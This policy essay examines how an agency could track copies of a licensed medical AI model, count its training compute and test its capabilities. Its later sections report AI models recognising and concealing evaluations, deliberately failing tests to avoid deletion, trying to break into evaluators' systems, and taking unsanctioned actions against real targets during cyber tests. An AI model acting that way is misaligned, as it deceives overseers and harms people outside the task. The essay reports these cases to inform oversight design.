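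Nuclear accounting has a related weakness. A state's records can balance while it builds a bomb with plutonium from a secret reactor, because that plutonium was never recorded. The IAEA tries to detect such undeclared work by other methods, such as swabbing surfaces in buildings for particles left by past nuclear activity. Copying a model file leaves no physical residue. It may leave entries in network logs, but the holder usually controls those logs.

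Counting copies would still be useful because a mismatch points to a problem, even though a match proves little. If inspectors find four copies where the records list five, somebody has lost a drive or deleted a file without recording it. If they find six, somebody is making copies outside the official procedure. A holder that makes such mistakes is probably easier to steal from, which the agency would want to know. But the count would mostly catch careless holders, since a dishonest one that kept its secret copy away from the declared sites would always pass.

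For files, then, seals matter more than balances, whereas INFCIRC/153 puts balances first. Some of the IAEA's seals contain electronics that log every opening and closing. If a drive of old checkpoints has spent six months offline in a cabinet with such a seal, and the log shows no openings, that is good evidence that nobody copied the drive during those months. Someone could still have copied it before the seal went on. Inspectors also can't seal a server that has to answer doctors' questions all day, so the copies in daily use would need some other protection.

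### Which rules would still work for a model

Limits on quantity would not work well for AI models. A one-tonne cap on nerve agent makes sense because a tonne can kill far more people than a gram, but anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand by the end of the day. For the same reason, models have no equivalent of the 100-gram laboratory, whose stock is too small to be worth declaring.

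The old 20% limit on the smallpox genome looks more promising, since a fifth of a model's weights will not run on its own, but five laboratories that each held a different fifth could assemble the whole. A limit on file size would also fail, because engineers can compress weights from sixteen bits each to four, often with only a modest loss of quality. The medical model would then take up 35 gigabytes, a quarter of its original size, and would still be a complete working model.

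Naming the permitted keepers works much better, because inspectors can then tell a lawful copy from an unlawful one. Having few keepers also makes seals and inspections affordable. Even with only two smallpox repositories, at the CDC and VECTOR, the WHO has fallen behind on inspections.

Notice before a transfer would matter more for AI models than for plutonium. A state can ask for a shipment of plutonium back and weigh what returns, but a hospital could return the drive containing a medical model and keep a copy without the original holder knowing. The agency would therefore need advance notice of transfers and the power to stop them, a power the IAEA lacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement that both sides give notice would also be worth adopting, because the agency could compare the two accounts.

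A ban on transfer would still apply to the model as a legal rule, but it would be harder to enforce. A state that gives away some of its nerve agent has less of it and must explain the difference in its next annual declaration, whereas a hospital group that gives away a copy of the weights still has the original and so has no shortfall to explain.

The Montreal Protocol's reports on leftovers are useful mainly because they carry the closing figure into the next year. A training run's leftovers are the checkpoints and the finished weights, and using them does not consume them. Canada's farmers used 45 of their 49 tonnes of methyl bromide in a year, whereas a research group could run the medical model for a decade and still have all of it. The entry would therefore stay on the form until somebody deleted the last copy.

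### Why smallpox may be the closest case

Smallpox is probably the best comparison of the four because the virus can be multiplied, much as a model can be copied. A laboratory that received one vial could grow more and send the original back, so an inventory of 450 vials is only weak evidence of how much virus exists. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) cautiously refers to two "known" collections with WHO approval. A custody declaration for a model should likewise call the copies it lists "known".

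It may also be possible to make the virus without a sample, which securing the stocks in Atlanta and Siberia would not prevent. The Institute of Medicine reports that by 1999 scientists had put the complete genome of one strain in GenBank, a public database. According to the WHO, an advisory group concluded in 2015 that making variola from sequence data would become easier and cheaper, that small laboratories with poor security might manage it, and that the risk of smallpox returning had therefore increased. Two years later a company announced that a Canadian scientist had built horsepox, a close relative, from scratch. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) calls this the first synthesis of a virus from the group that includes both.

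Someone can also recreate an AI model without a stolen copy, through distillation or a new training run, and even a perfect list of copies would not reveal either.

In some respects the model would be harder to contain than the smallpox virus. Growing smallpox takes skill, and a mistake could kill the person doing it. Making live virus from a genetic sequence is harder still. Running the model's weights takes only a couple of H100s and ordinary software. Demand for the model would also be higher. Few people want smallpox, which must have made it easier to persuade all but two laboratories to give it up, but many hospitals would want copies of a good medical model.

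The smallpox rules have a respectable record. Nobody is known to have caught the disease since 1978, although the WHO has never been able to show that its list of virus stocks is complete. It is hard to judge how much credit the rules deserve, because a list may have little effect on whether anyone tries to release a virus.

They have been less successful at ending the permission. A WHO committee voted unanimously in 1994 to recommend destroying the remaining virus, and most members wanted it done by June 1996. The World Health Assembly postponed this to June 1999, and both collections still exist. According to the Institute of Medicine, one argument for delay was that terrorists or hostile states might have unregistered stocks, so researchers needed live virus to develop drugs and vaccines. The holder of an AI model could similarly argue that it should keep its copy to study the danger,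 since nobody can rule out that another copy has been stolen. An agency that wanted the medical model deleted after ten years would do well to write the date into the exemption at the start, while the developer still needed its permission.

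## Counting the compute a run actually used

There is less agreement on how to count a training run's FLOP than on how to weigh plutonium or methyl bromide. Two honest engineers could reach totals more than 50% apart for the same run because they disagree about which operations belong to it. Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no standard method existed, and the rules others have proposed since then conflict. For the medical run, whether the holder broke the terms of its exemption depends on which rule is used.

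### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. For every token of training text, the network makes a prediction and then adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The prediction takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) and the adjustment takes about four. The total compute C, for a model with P weights and D tokens of training text, is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

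For the medical model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 6 trillion, or 2.52×10^24 FLOP. The agency can get the parameter count, P, from the weights file. The number of training tokens, D, is harder to check because the finished weights don't show it, so inspectors would need the training logs.

The formula suits models that use all their weights on every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so using the larger number would overstate its compute about eighteenfold. The formula also leaves out the compute used to compare each token with earlier ones in the same passage. In a typical model with 70 billion weights, that adds perhaps 5% if the passages are 8,000 tokens long, but more than 50% if they are 128,000.

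The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed, and U (utilisation) is the fraction of that peak achieved. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format, and 40% is a plausible utilisation for a large run. At that rate, each chip performs 1.43×10^18 FLOP an hour, so pretraining takes about 1.77 million chip-hours, or 37 days on 2,000 H100s. The more optimistic figures from Scher and colleagues imply about 10^15 FLOP per second from each H100, which is its full 16-bit speed or about half its 8-bit speed.

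The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both formulas and let developers use either. An agency should ask for both results, but agreement between them doesn't necessarily confirm the total. Inspectors can check chip-hours against power records, but utilisation is much harder to verify. The same 1.77 million chip-hours would amount to 2.2×10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation and 2.8×10^24 at 45%. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the total from the 6 × P × D formula by what the chips could have done at full speed. If the holder did that, the two methods would agree even if it had lied about the number of tokens. Inspectors would need their own utilisation figure, perhaps from timing a short stretch of training on the same machines.

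Even if the utilisation figure can't be trusted, chip-hours limit how much compute a run could have used. In 1.77 million chip-hours, H100s can perform at most 6.3×10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The maximum doubles for 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, but the final report would still have to state the number format so that the agency knows which peak speed to use.

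### Two percent over the limit

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model towards the answers that scored well. Suppose the medical model generates 500 billion tokens in this stage. Generating each token takes two operations per weight, for a total of 7×10^22 FLOP. Training on each token takes another six operations per weight, or 2.1×10^23 FLOP in total. The stage adds 2.8×10^23 FLOP to the run.

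Machine failures also add compute, because the holder reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. If the repeated work equals 10% of pretraining, it adds about 2.5×10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 3.05×10^24 FLOP, roughly 2% more than the agency authorised. Without it, the total is 2.80×10^24 FLOP, which is within the limit.

The Commission's guidelines are unclear about which total is right. Their general rule is that developers should account for all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and work lost in a crash contributes nothing. But under the guidelines, developers should also include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and the lost steps did update the parameters before the crash undid them. Restarts are not on the list of what developers may leave out.

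The guidelines accept any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, partly because developers may have to make it before training finishes. That is probably accurate enough for deciding which companies must give the Commission a risk assessment. It is far too loose for a limit on what a holder may do, because a holder could use 3.9×10^24 FLOP, report 3.0×10^24 and stay inside the margin. Once a run is over, the holder has complete logs, so the agency could reasonably ask for accuracy to within 5%. Even a 5% margin is wider than the 2% at issue here, and rounding to two significant figures, as the Commission requires, would turn 3.05 into 3.1. The agency would do better to state in the exemption whether restarts count, and set the limit accordingly.

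Crashes and deliberate rollbacks probably deserve different treatment. A crash leaves little behind except the checkpoint from which training resumes. In a deliberate rollback, engineers return to an earlier checkpoint because training has gone badly or because they want to try a different mix of data. The branch they abandon may be a working model with several checkpoints of its own. The holder should have to list those checkpoints in the custody declaration, and the final report should probably include the compute that produced them.

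### Which operations belong to the run

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the broadest rule, which would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, with a few exceptions. They worry that under a narrow rule developers would shift compute into whatever was exempt. They criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving out discarded branches and recomputation. Heim and Koessler had recommended following the forum's guidance and counting only pretraining.

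Recomputation saves memory. Training produces intermediate results that the adjustment step needs later, and a developer short of memory can discard them and calculate them again. At most this repeats the whole prediction step, which raises training from six operations per weight to eight. For the medical run that would add about 1×10^24 FLOP, four times as much as the restarts. The European Commission leaves recomputation out of its count. That seems right if the count is meant to track what the model has learned, since repeating the arithmetic doesn't add to that. But recomputation still takes chip time, so a limit that inspectors enforce through chip-hours would need an allowance for it.

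Rejected runs are a stronger reason for the broad rule. Suppose the holder trained the medical model three times from scratch and chose the best one. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave out work that improves a model only through lessons its engineers learned, and the two rejected runs might qualify. The holder could then report 2.52×10^24 FLOP of pretraining when its chips had performed 7.56×10^24. It would also have three trained models, with the compute for two of them missing from the total. An agency concerned with what remains in storage needs every large run in the report, including the rejected ones.

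Generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, can also take a lot of compute. In a joint article, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and policy writers from Google DeepMind estimate that producing the synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25% as much compute as pretraining it, an unusually high share. The Commission counts the compute used to generate such data, including samples the developer throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model with 400 billion parameters wrote 500 billion tokens for the medical run, that would add 4×10^23 FLOP and put the holder over its limit even without the restarts.

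The exception for public data leaves a loophole, because a developer could publish its synthetic text before training on it. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, mainly because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace. But they suggest regulators might still count anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the project began.

The rules differ even more over a model that starts from somebody else's weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the original model counts toward the new model's total. A holder that began with an open model trained on 6×10^24 FLOP would be at twice its limit before it did any training of its own. Casper and colleagues would count the same project from zero, although they accept that regulators may want a special rule when the open model was already above a threshold.

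Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, raises a similar problem. The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the teacher. Casper and colleagues would include it unless the teacher was openly available. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from another DeepSeek model, R1. The company reported that V3 cost less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the training of R1. Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute.

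Adding a teacher model's entire training compute to every student's total would count the same operations many times and defeat the purpose of a limit on a single run. Leaving the teacher out of the report would hide where much of the student's ability came from. The simplest solution is to list the teacher on a separate line, with its name and, if known, its training compute, and to exclude that compute from the total the agency compares with the limit.

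| Item | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Medical run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted | 2.52×10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, with the answers generated for it | Counted | Counted | 0.28×10^24 |
| Work lost in restarts | Not mentioned | Counted | 0.25×10^24 |
| Recomputation to save memory | Left out | Counted | Up to 1.0×10^24 |
| Private synthetic text | Counted, with discarded samples | Counted | 0.4×10^24 in the example above |
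| Failed experiments | Left out | Counted | 5.04×10^24 for two rejected full runs |
| Training a teacher | Left out | Counted unless open | Possibly more than the run itself |
| Training a model that scores answers | Left out | Counted | Depends on the method |
| Open weights used as a starting point | Counted | Left out, with exceptions | None |
| Safety testing | Left out | Left out if it only reduces risk | Usually small |

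With no synthetic data, failed runs or teacher models, the medical run comes to 2.52×10^24 FLOP if only pretraining counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, it comes to 2.80×10^24 or 3.05×10^24 FLOP, depending on the restarts. If the holder used full recomputation and the agency counted everything, the total is about 4×10^24 FLOP.

Counting only pretraining made more sense in 2024. Heim and Koessler argued that research linking compute to performance was based on pretraining, and that measuring every later round of fine-tuning was impractical. They estimated that fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as pretraining in most cases, and the highest share they knew of for a large model was 14%. But later training can improve a model a lot even when it uses little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. That training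 probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Some of the gain came from o1 generating longer reasoning before answering.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Anthropic figures reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Here too, a count of pretraining compute would have left out whatever made the later versions better.

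Even a total that includes every stage can also hide how the compute was divided among them. The holder of the medical model could move 2×10^23 FLOP from pretraining to reinforcement learning, end up with a model that reasons much better, and report the same number. Epoch AI and its co-authors do not think anyone yet knows how to weight the different kinds of compute. They suggest research into better measures, more testing of models and perhaps regulation of whole organisations. In the meantime, an agency can at least ask for the compute used in each stage separately.

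### When a run counts as over

The holder cannot total its compute until it knows when to stop counting, and current rules set no end date. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the developer does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model, even after release. California's count also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Those laws can leave the count open indefinitely because they only test whether a model has crossed a threshold. An exemption has to close, because the final report is due and the chips are needed elsewhere.

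Ending the count at the last step of pretraining would leave out reinforcement learning, though that date is easy to find in the logs. A count that ran until release would include it, but a holder that only used the model privately would never have to report. A holder might also claim for years that a model was still in training while doctors used it every day.

A workable definition would end the run at the first of four events: the holder completes the last training step in its approved plan, 30 days pass without any training, the exemption expires, or anyone outside the development team begins using the model for real work. The plan would have to include reinforcement learning. Unused compute would lapse, so a holder that finished at 2.8×10^24 FLOP could not save the remaining 2×10^23 for the following year. Any later training would need its own declaration.

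This would be stricter than normal industry practice, where developers often keep training a model after releasing it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both probably keep pretraining existing models and release later checkpoints as new versions (reply to backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A holder that wanted to do this would have to name each planned release in its application.

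### Comparing the result with the estimate

The agency would already have an estimate from the application. Under European law, the Commission similarly expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pretraining run and to keep tracking it afterwards. Developers who learn that the total will cross 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how they made the estimate. California's law also covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

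In the final report, the holder could compare the actual figures with the estimate line by line. Suppose the medical developer had predicted 2.52×10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 0.20×10^24 for reinforcement learning and 0.13×10^24 for restarts, or 2.85×10^24 in all, and the actual total was 0.20×10^24 higher. Reinforcement learning accounts for 0.08×10^24 of the difference and restarts for the other 0.12×10^24. Neither overrun is suspicious, and the restarts should appear in the crash logs.

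The holder would have more trouble explaining why it didn't stop. When pretraining finished, it had used 2.77×10^24 FLOP, including the restarts, and had 0.23×10^24 left. Each token of reinforcement learning uses about 5.6×10^11 FLOP, so the remainder was enough for roughly 410 billion tokens instead of 500 billion. The holder could have stopped there or asked for a larger allowance. An agency might forgive a 2% overrun that the holder had warned it about, but it should be less lenient about one it first learned of from the final report.

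The hardware figures also need interpretation, because chips are often inefficient at generating text, spending much of their time moving weights in and out of memory. If they reached only 10% of peak speed while the medical model was writing its 500 billion tokens, the writing alone would take about 196,000 chip-hours, and the whole project would take 2.29 million. An inspector who assumed 40% utilisation throughout would calculate 3.26×10^24 FLOP and suspect the holder of hiding 0.2×10^24 FLOP, even though the holder had told the truth. Reporting chip-hours and utilisation separately for each stage would prevent that mistake.

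Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised reports that auditors can check, with a justification for each estimate and each exempted activity. They would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on them. Much safety training also makes a model more useful, so a developer could easily stretch this category, and the justifications would be especially helpful here.

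They also propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, because each can expose errors in the other. A holder that buys synthetic text from another company may not know how much compute went into it, but it will have an invoice. At $2 per chip-hour, the medical project would cost about $4.6 million in chip time, so a bill for $8 million would raise questions.

Even a careful report on one run could leave out hours that the holder had recorded under another project. To find those hours, an auditor would need usage records for all of the company's chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes collecting some of this information by tracking how AI laboratories divide their compute among different uses. The company has published figures of its own and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company.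 If a holder's chips had run for 10 million hours in a year and its declared projects added up to 8 million, the agency would know to ask about the other 2 million.

### Anthropic's figures and the outside estimates

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had few chances to check their estimates. Anthropic provided one on 4 December 2026 with Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of that year's Claude models. Some used considerably less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages, according to backslashN, which cites McCandlish.

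Nesov explained in the same thread how his estimate had gone wrong. He had guessed from prices and hardware that the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3×10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, equivalent to a run on some 50,000 H100s. He now thinks the equivalent of 25,000 is more likely, with 16-bit arithmetic, lower utilisation, a smaller model and less training text for its size. These revisions change nearly every term in both formulas. He adds that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so its largest ones may well have exceeded 10^26.

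If a well-informed outsider can misjudge the training compute of a model that millions of people use by a factor of two or more, an agency could not rely on public evidence to catch a holder that reported only half its total. It would need the logs, the chip records and someone on site. A signed figure from the holder is also worth having because there may be no other good source.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for anyone who treats a low compute total as reassuring. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. He thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own could miss capable models, and says an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, escaped regulation because of that threshold. Since June, Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. It expects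 the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

Anthropic has not said how far below 10^26 FLOP its most efficient models were, so it is unclear whether the medical run's limit of 3×10^24 FLOP is low enough to be safe. The agency could lower the limit for new exemptions as algorithms improve, but holders of earlier exemptions would already have their models.

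The commenter backslashN considers the news bad for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute, and another commenter in the thread argues that it makes covert projects easier. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established. The concern applies mainly to undeclared runs. When inspectors know where the chips are and how long they ran, they can still check whether a holder kept to its limit, however much the model learned from each FLOP.

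Nesov also suspects that one of the Claude models below 10^26, Opus 4.8, may have learned partly from a larger model, Mythos 5. That is only a guess, but if the medical developer had a much larger model from before the agreement, it could likewise use that model as a teacher, stay within 3×10^24 FLOP and produce a far better model than that much compute would normally produce. Its total would be correct under the Commission's counting rules, and the agency would not know about the teacher unless the final report had a line for it.

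## Reporting what the finished model can do

The compute total is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the final report also needs a section on capability, based on tests of the finished model. Test results are less exact than chip records because the same weights can score well or badly depending on how a tester runs them. The holder would therefore have to describe the testing conditions as carefully as the results.

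### Similar loss, different abilities

Pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, might seem a good substitute for these tests. Kaplan warns against relying on it, and his main evidence is a comparison with a capability index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

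| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. A rule against any model with a loss under 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

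The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, point out that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the capability index has not sped up as much. Before that, loss had barely moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He adds that figures from different companies are hard to compare, partly because each company splits text into tokens differently.

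According to 机器之心, Kaplan also worries about gaming. A developer that wanted its model to look weaker could raise the loss, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining, without making the product worse after reinforcement learning. To lower its capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. The point about the index is less convincing for an exemption, because the holder of the medical model could test it with little effort for the agency and then sell it to hospitals with its full capabilities. The agency should therefore compare the final report with what the holder tells its customers.

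### One score for many skills

Anthropic's index is its own version of one that Epoch AI maintains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α that sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

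score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, the model gets half the questions right. If α is 2 and C is half a unit above D, it gets 73%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. Their results rank the four OpenAI models in the same order as Anthropic's index.

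Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully capture a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The medical model's abilities would probably be more uneven. If it were mediocre at programming and mathematics but excellent at virology, its overall score could make it look harmless. The agency would need separate results for the skills that could do the most damage, such as designing pathogens and breaking into computers. It should also ask for results on the medical work that justified the exemption, since there would be little reason to keep the model if it were bad at medicine.

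### What to record for each test

For a single test of the medical model, the entry in the final report might look like this, with invented results:

| Entry | What the holder might report |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Final weights, with their hash |
| Task | 100 problems in planning virology experiments |
| Tools | Code and a library of papers, no internet |
| Attempts | 10 per problem |
| Computation | Up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with scores at four lower limits |
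| Safeguards | Off |
| Result | 22% on a single attempt, 41% within ten, still rising at the highest limit |
| Tester | Outside laboratory with full access to the weights; the holder could not edit its findings |
| Expiry | Six months after the test |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The agency could use the hash to confirm years later that the model in storage is the one the laboratory tested.

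The report should give the model's success rate for one attempt and for many. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on one try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty independent tries, and anyone who can tell which answer works can easily make fifty tries.

Tests of dangerous skills should run with safeguards off, because a thief who had the weights could remove most of the safeguards. Testing this way is already standard in cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If the holder planned to sell access over the internet, the agency would also want results with the safeguards on, to see what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

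The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's safeguards off and with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Readers need to know both test conditions to judge what those nine runs imply about the model as customers use it.

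Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their tests. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models were supposed to be working in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. Inspectors should therefore check the network logs as well as the form.

High scores need checking too, because models sometimes cheat. A misconfiguration had made one AISI test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. A model that finds the answer file has not shown that it can do the task, so somebody has to read the transcripts before the holder reports the score.

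### How much computation each task gets

A model working on a hard problem uses tokens to write out its reasoning, try things and correct mistakes. Testers usually cap the number of tokens it can use. In 2026 AISI researchers raised the cap in steps on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare, and recorded the score at each level. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, success on the cyber tasks rose steadily with the cap, and about 8% of those tasks went unsolved until models had at least 10 million tokens. On software benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. Models completed one simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only when testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

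A low token cap reduces measured performance most on long tasks, because models run out of tokens on those first. AISI estimates how long a skilled person would need for each cyber task, and then the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a regulator that never raised its cap would underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

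Extra computation does not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. If the developer of a medical model set its token limit where the health scores levelled off, and then used the same limit for cyber tests, it would unintentionally report a cyber score that was far too low.

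The agency could avoid this by asking for scores at increasingly large budgets until the scores stop rising. If they are still rising at the highest budget, the last score is only a minimum for what the model can do. These tests would need only modest compute for the medical model. An attempt that uses 50 million tokens takes about 7×10^18 FLOP, or 20 chip-hours at 10% of peak speed. A thousand attempts would use around 1% of the chip time that went into the project.

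### Who ran the tests

The holder knows the model best but has the most to lose from an alarming result. Outside testers are more credible, but only if the report also states how much they could see and publish. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An agency could receive such evidence in confidence, though companies might not trust the agency to keep it secret.

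*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a good example for the statement of access to follow. The reviewers disclosed that they had worked only from Anthropic's own report and that the company could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. Readers can therefore tell that the review checks Anthropic's reasoning and that the reviewers did not test the model themselves.

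Voluntary outside testing can also lapse. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to bring in would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. An exemption could require similar access for outside evaluators during the last weeks of a training run, while the agency can still stop it.

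### Models that suspect a test

Even a careful outsider with full access may get a misleading result if the model can recognise a test. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

That figure alone does not show that the model behaved differently in tests. The agency would also want the rate in real use, because if the model raised the possibility of being tested just as often there, it could not tell tests from real use. Other models have been able to tell them apart. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A tester who only read what the model wrote would have missed most of the cases in which it recognized a test.

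Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) explains that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company gives little indication of how those choices changed, which is the main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

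Good behaviour during a test would therefore be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. A high score on a virology test would still be strong evidence of skill, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks except by cheating. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. An agency that could order dangerous models deleted would give them the same reason to fail, with a real threat of deletion.

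A model's bad behaviour is informative even when the model treats the situation as simulated. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on people who had no part in the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence. Otherwise a holder could dismiss any embarrassing result by citing a line where the model mentioned a simulation.

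One remedy is to give outside testers access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers, as Apollo Research (2026) advocates. Testers could then suppress the internal signs of awareness of being tested, repeat the test and report both results. If the medical model behaved much worse the second time, the agency would know not to trust the first result. The problem may be milder in models of its size, but the agency should not assume so. The medical model would be trained with reinforcement learning, and Hobbhahn puts the rate of awareness at 20.6% for some experimental models trained that way, compared with 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

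### Which checkpoint to test

The final weights may not be the most capable ones in storage. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a checkpoint from just before that stage may answer questions the final model will not. Training on medical tasks could also weaken other skills. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. Those were separate models, but checkpoints from a single run may well show the same unevenness.

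Developers sometimes give testers too early a version of the model. According to Anthropic's account of the tests on Claude Opus 4.6, which the LessWrong writer Ivanov quotes, Apollo Research received an early checkpoint on 24 January and another two days later. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo felt it could conclude little about the model's alignment. Even a clear result would have applied only to those two checkpoints, since any later training could have changed the result.

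Fully testing every checkpoint would be expensive, and most of the tests would be wasted on versions that are plainly worse. The holder of the medical model could instead give every checkpoint a short set of questions, then run the full tests on the final model and on whichever checkpoint did best at each dangerous skill. That may mean one checkpoint for virology and another for hacking. A holder that found this too much trouble could delete the old checkpoints, which the agency would probably welcome.

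### When a result expires

Unlike the compute total, a capability result goes out of date even if nobody changes the weights. Users discover better prompts, and programmers build software that lets a model search, run code and check its answers. As tokens get cheaper, an attempt that uses 50 million of them may become routine. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about an earlier Anthropic model, says that testers with shallow access may fail to draw out dangerous abilities that users, with much more time and newer techniques, eventually find.

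Article XIII of the MIRI draft would allow officials to retest old models, but only if someone decided to. Putting an expiry date on the test results in the final report would make the retest automatic. Six months seems reasonable, since the EU's code already expects updates that often for a company's most capable models. The results should expire sooner if a new tool greatly improves comparable models, or if prices fall enough that ordinary users can afford ten times the token budget used in the tests.

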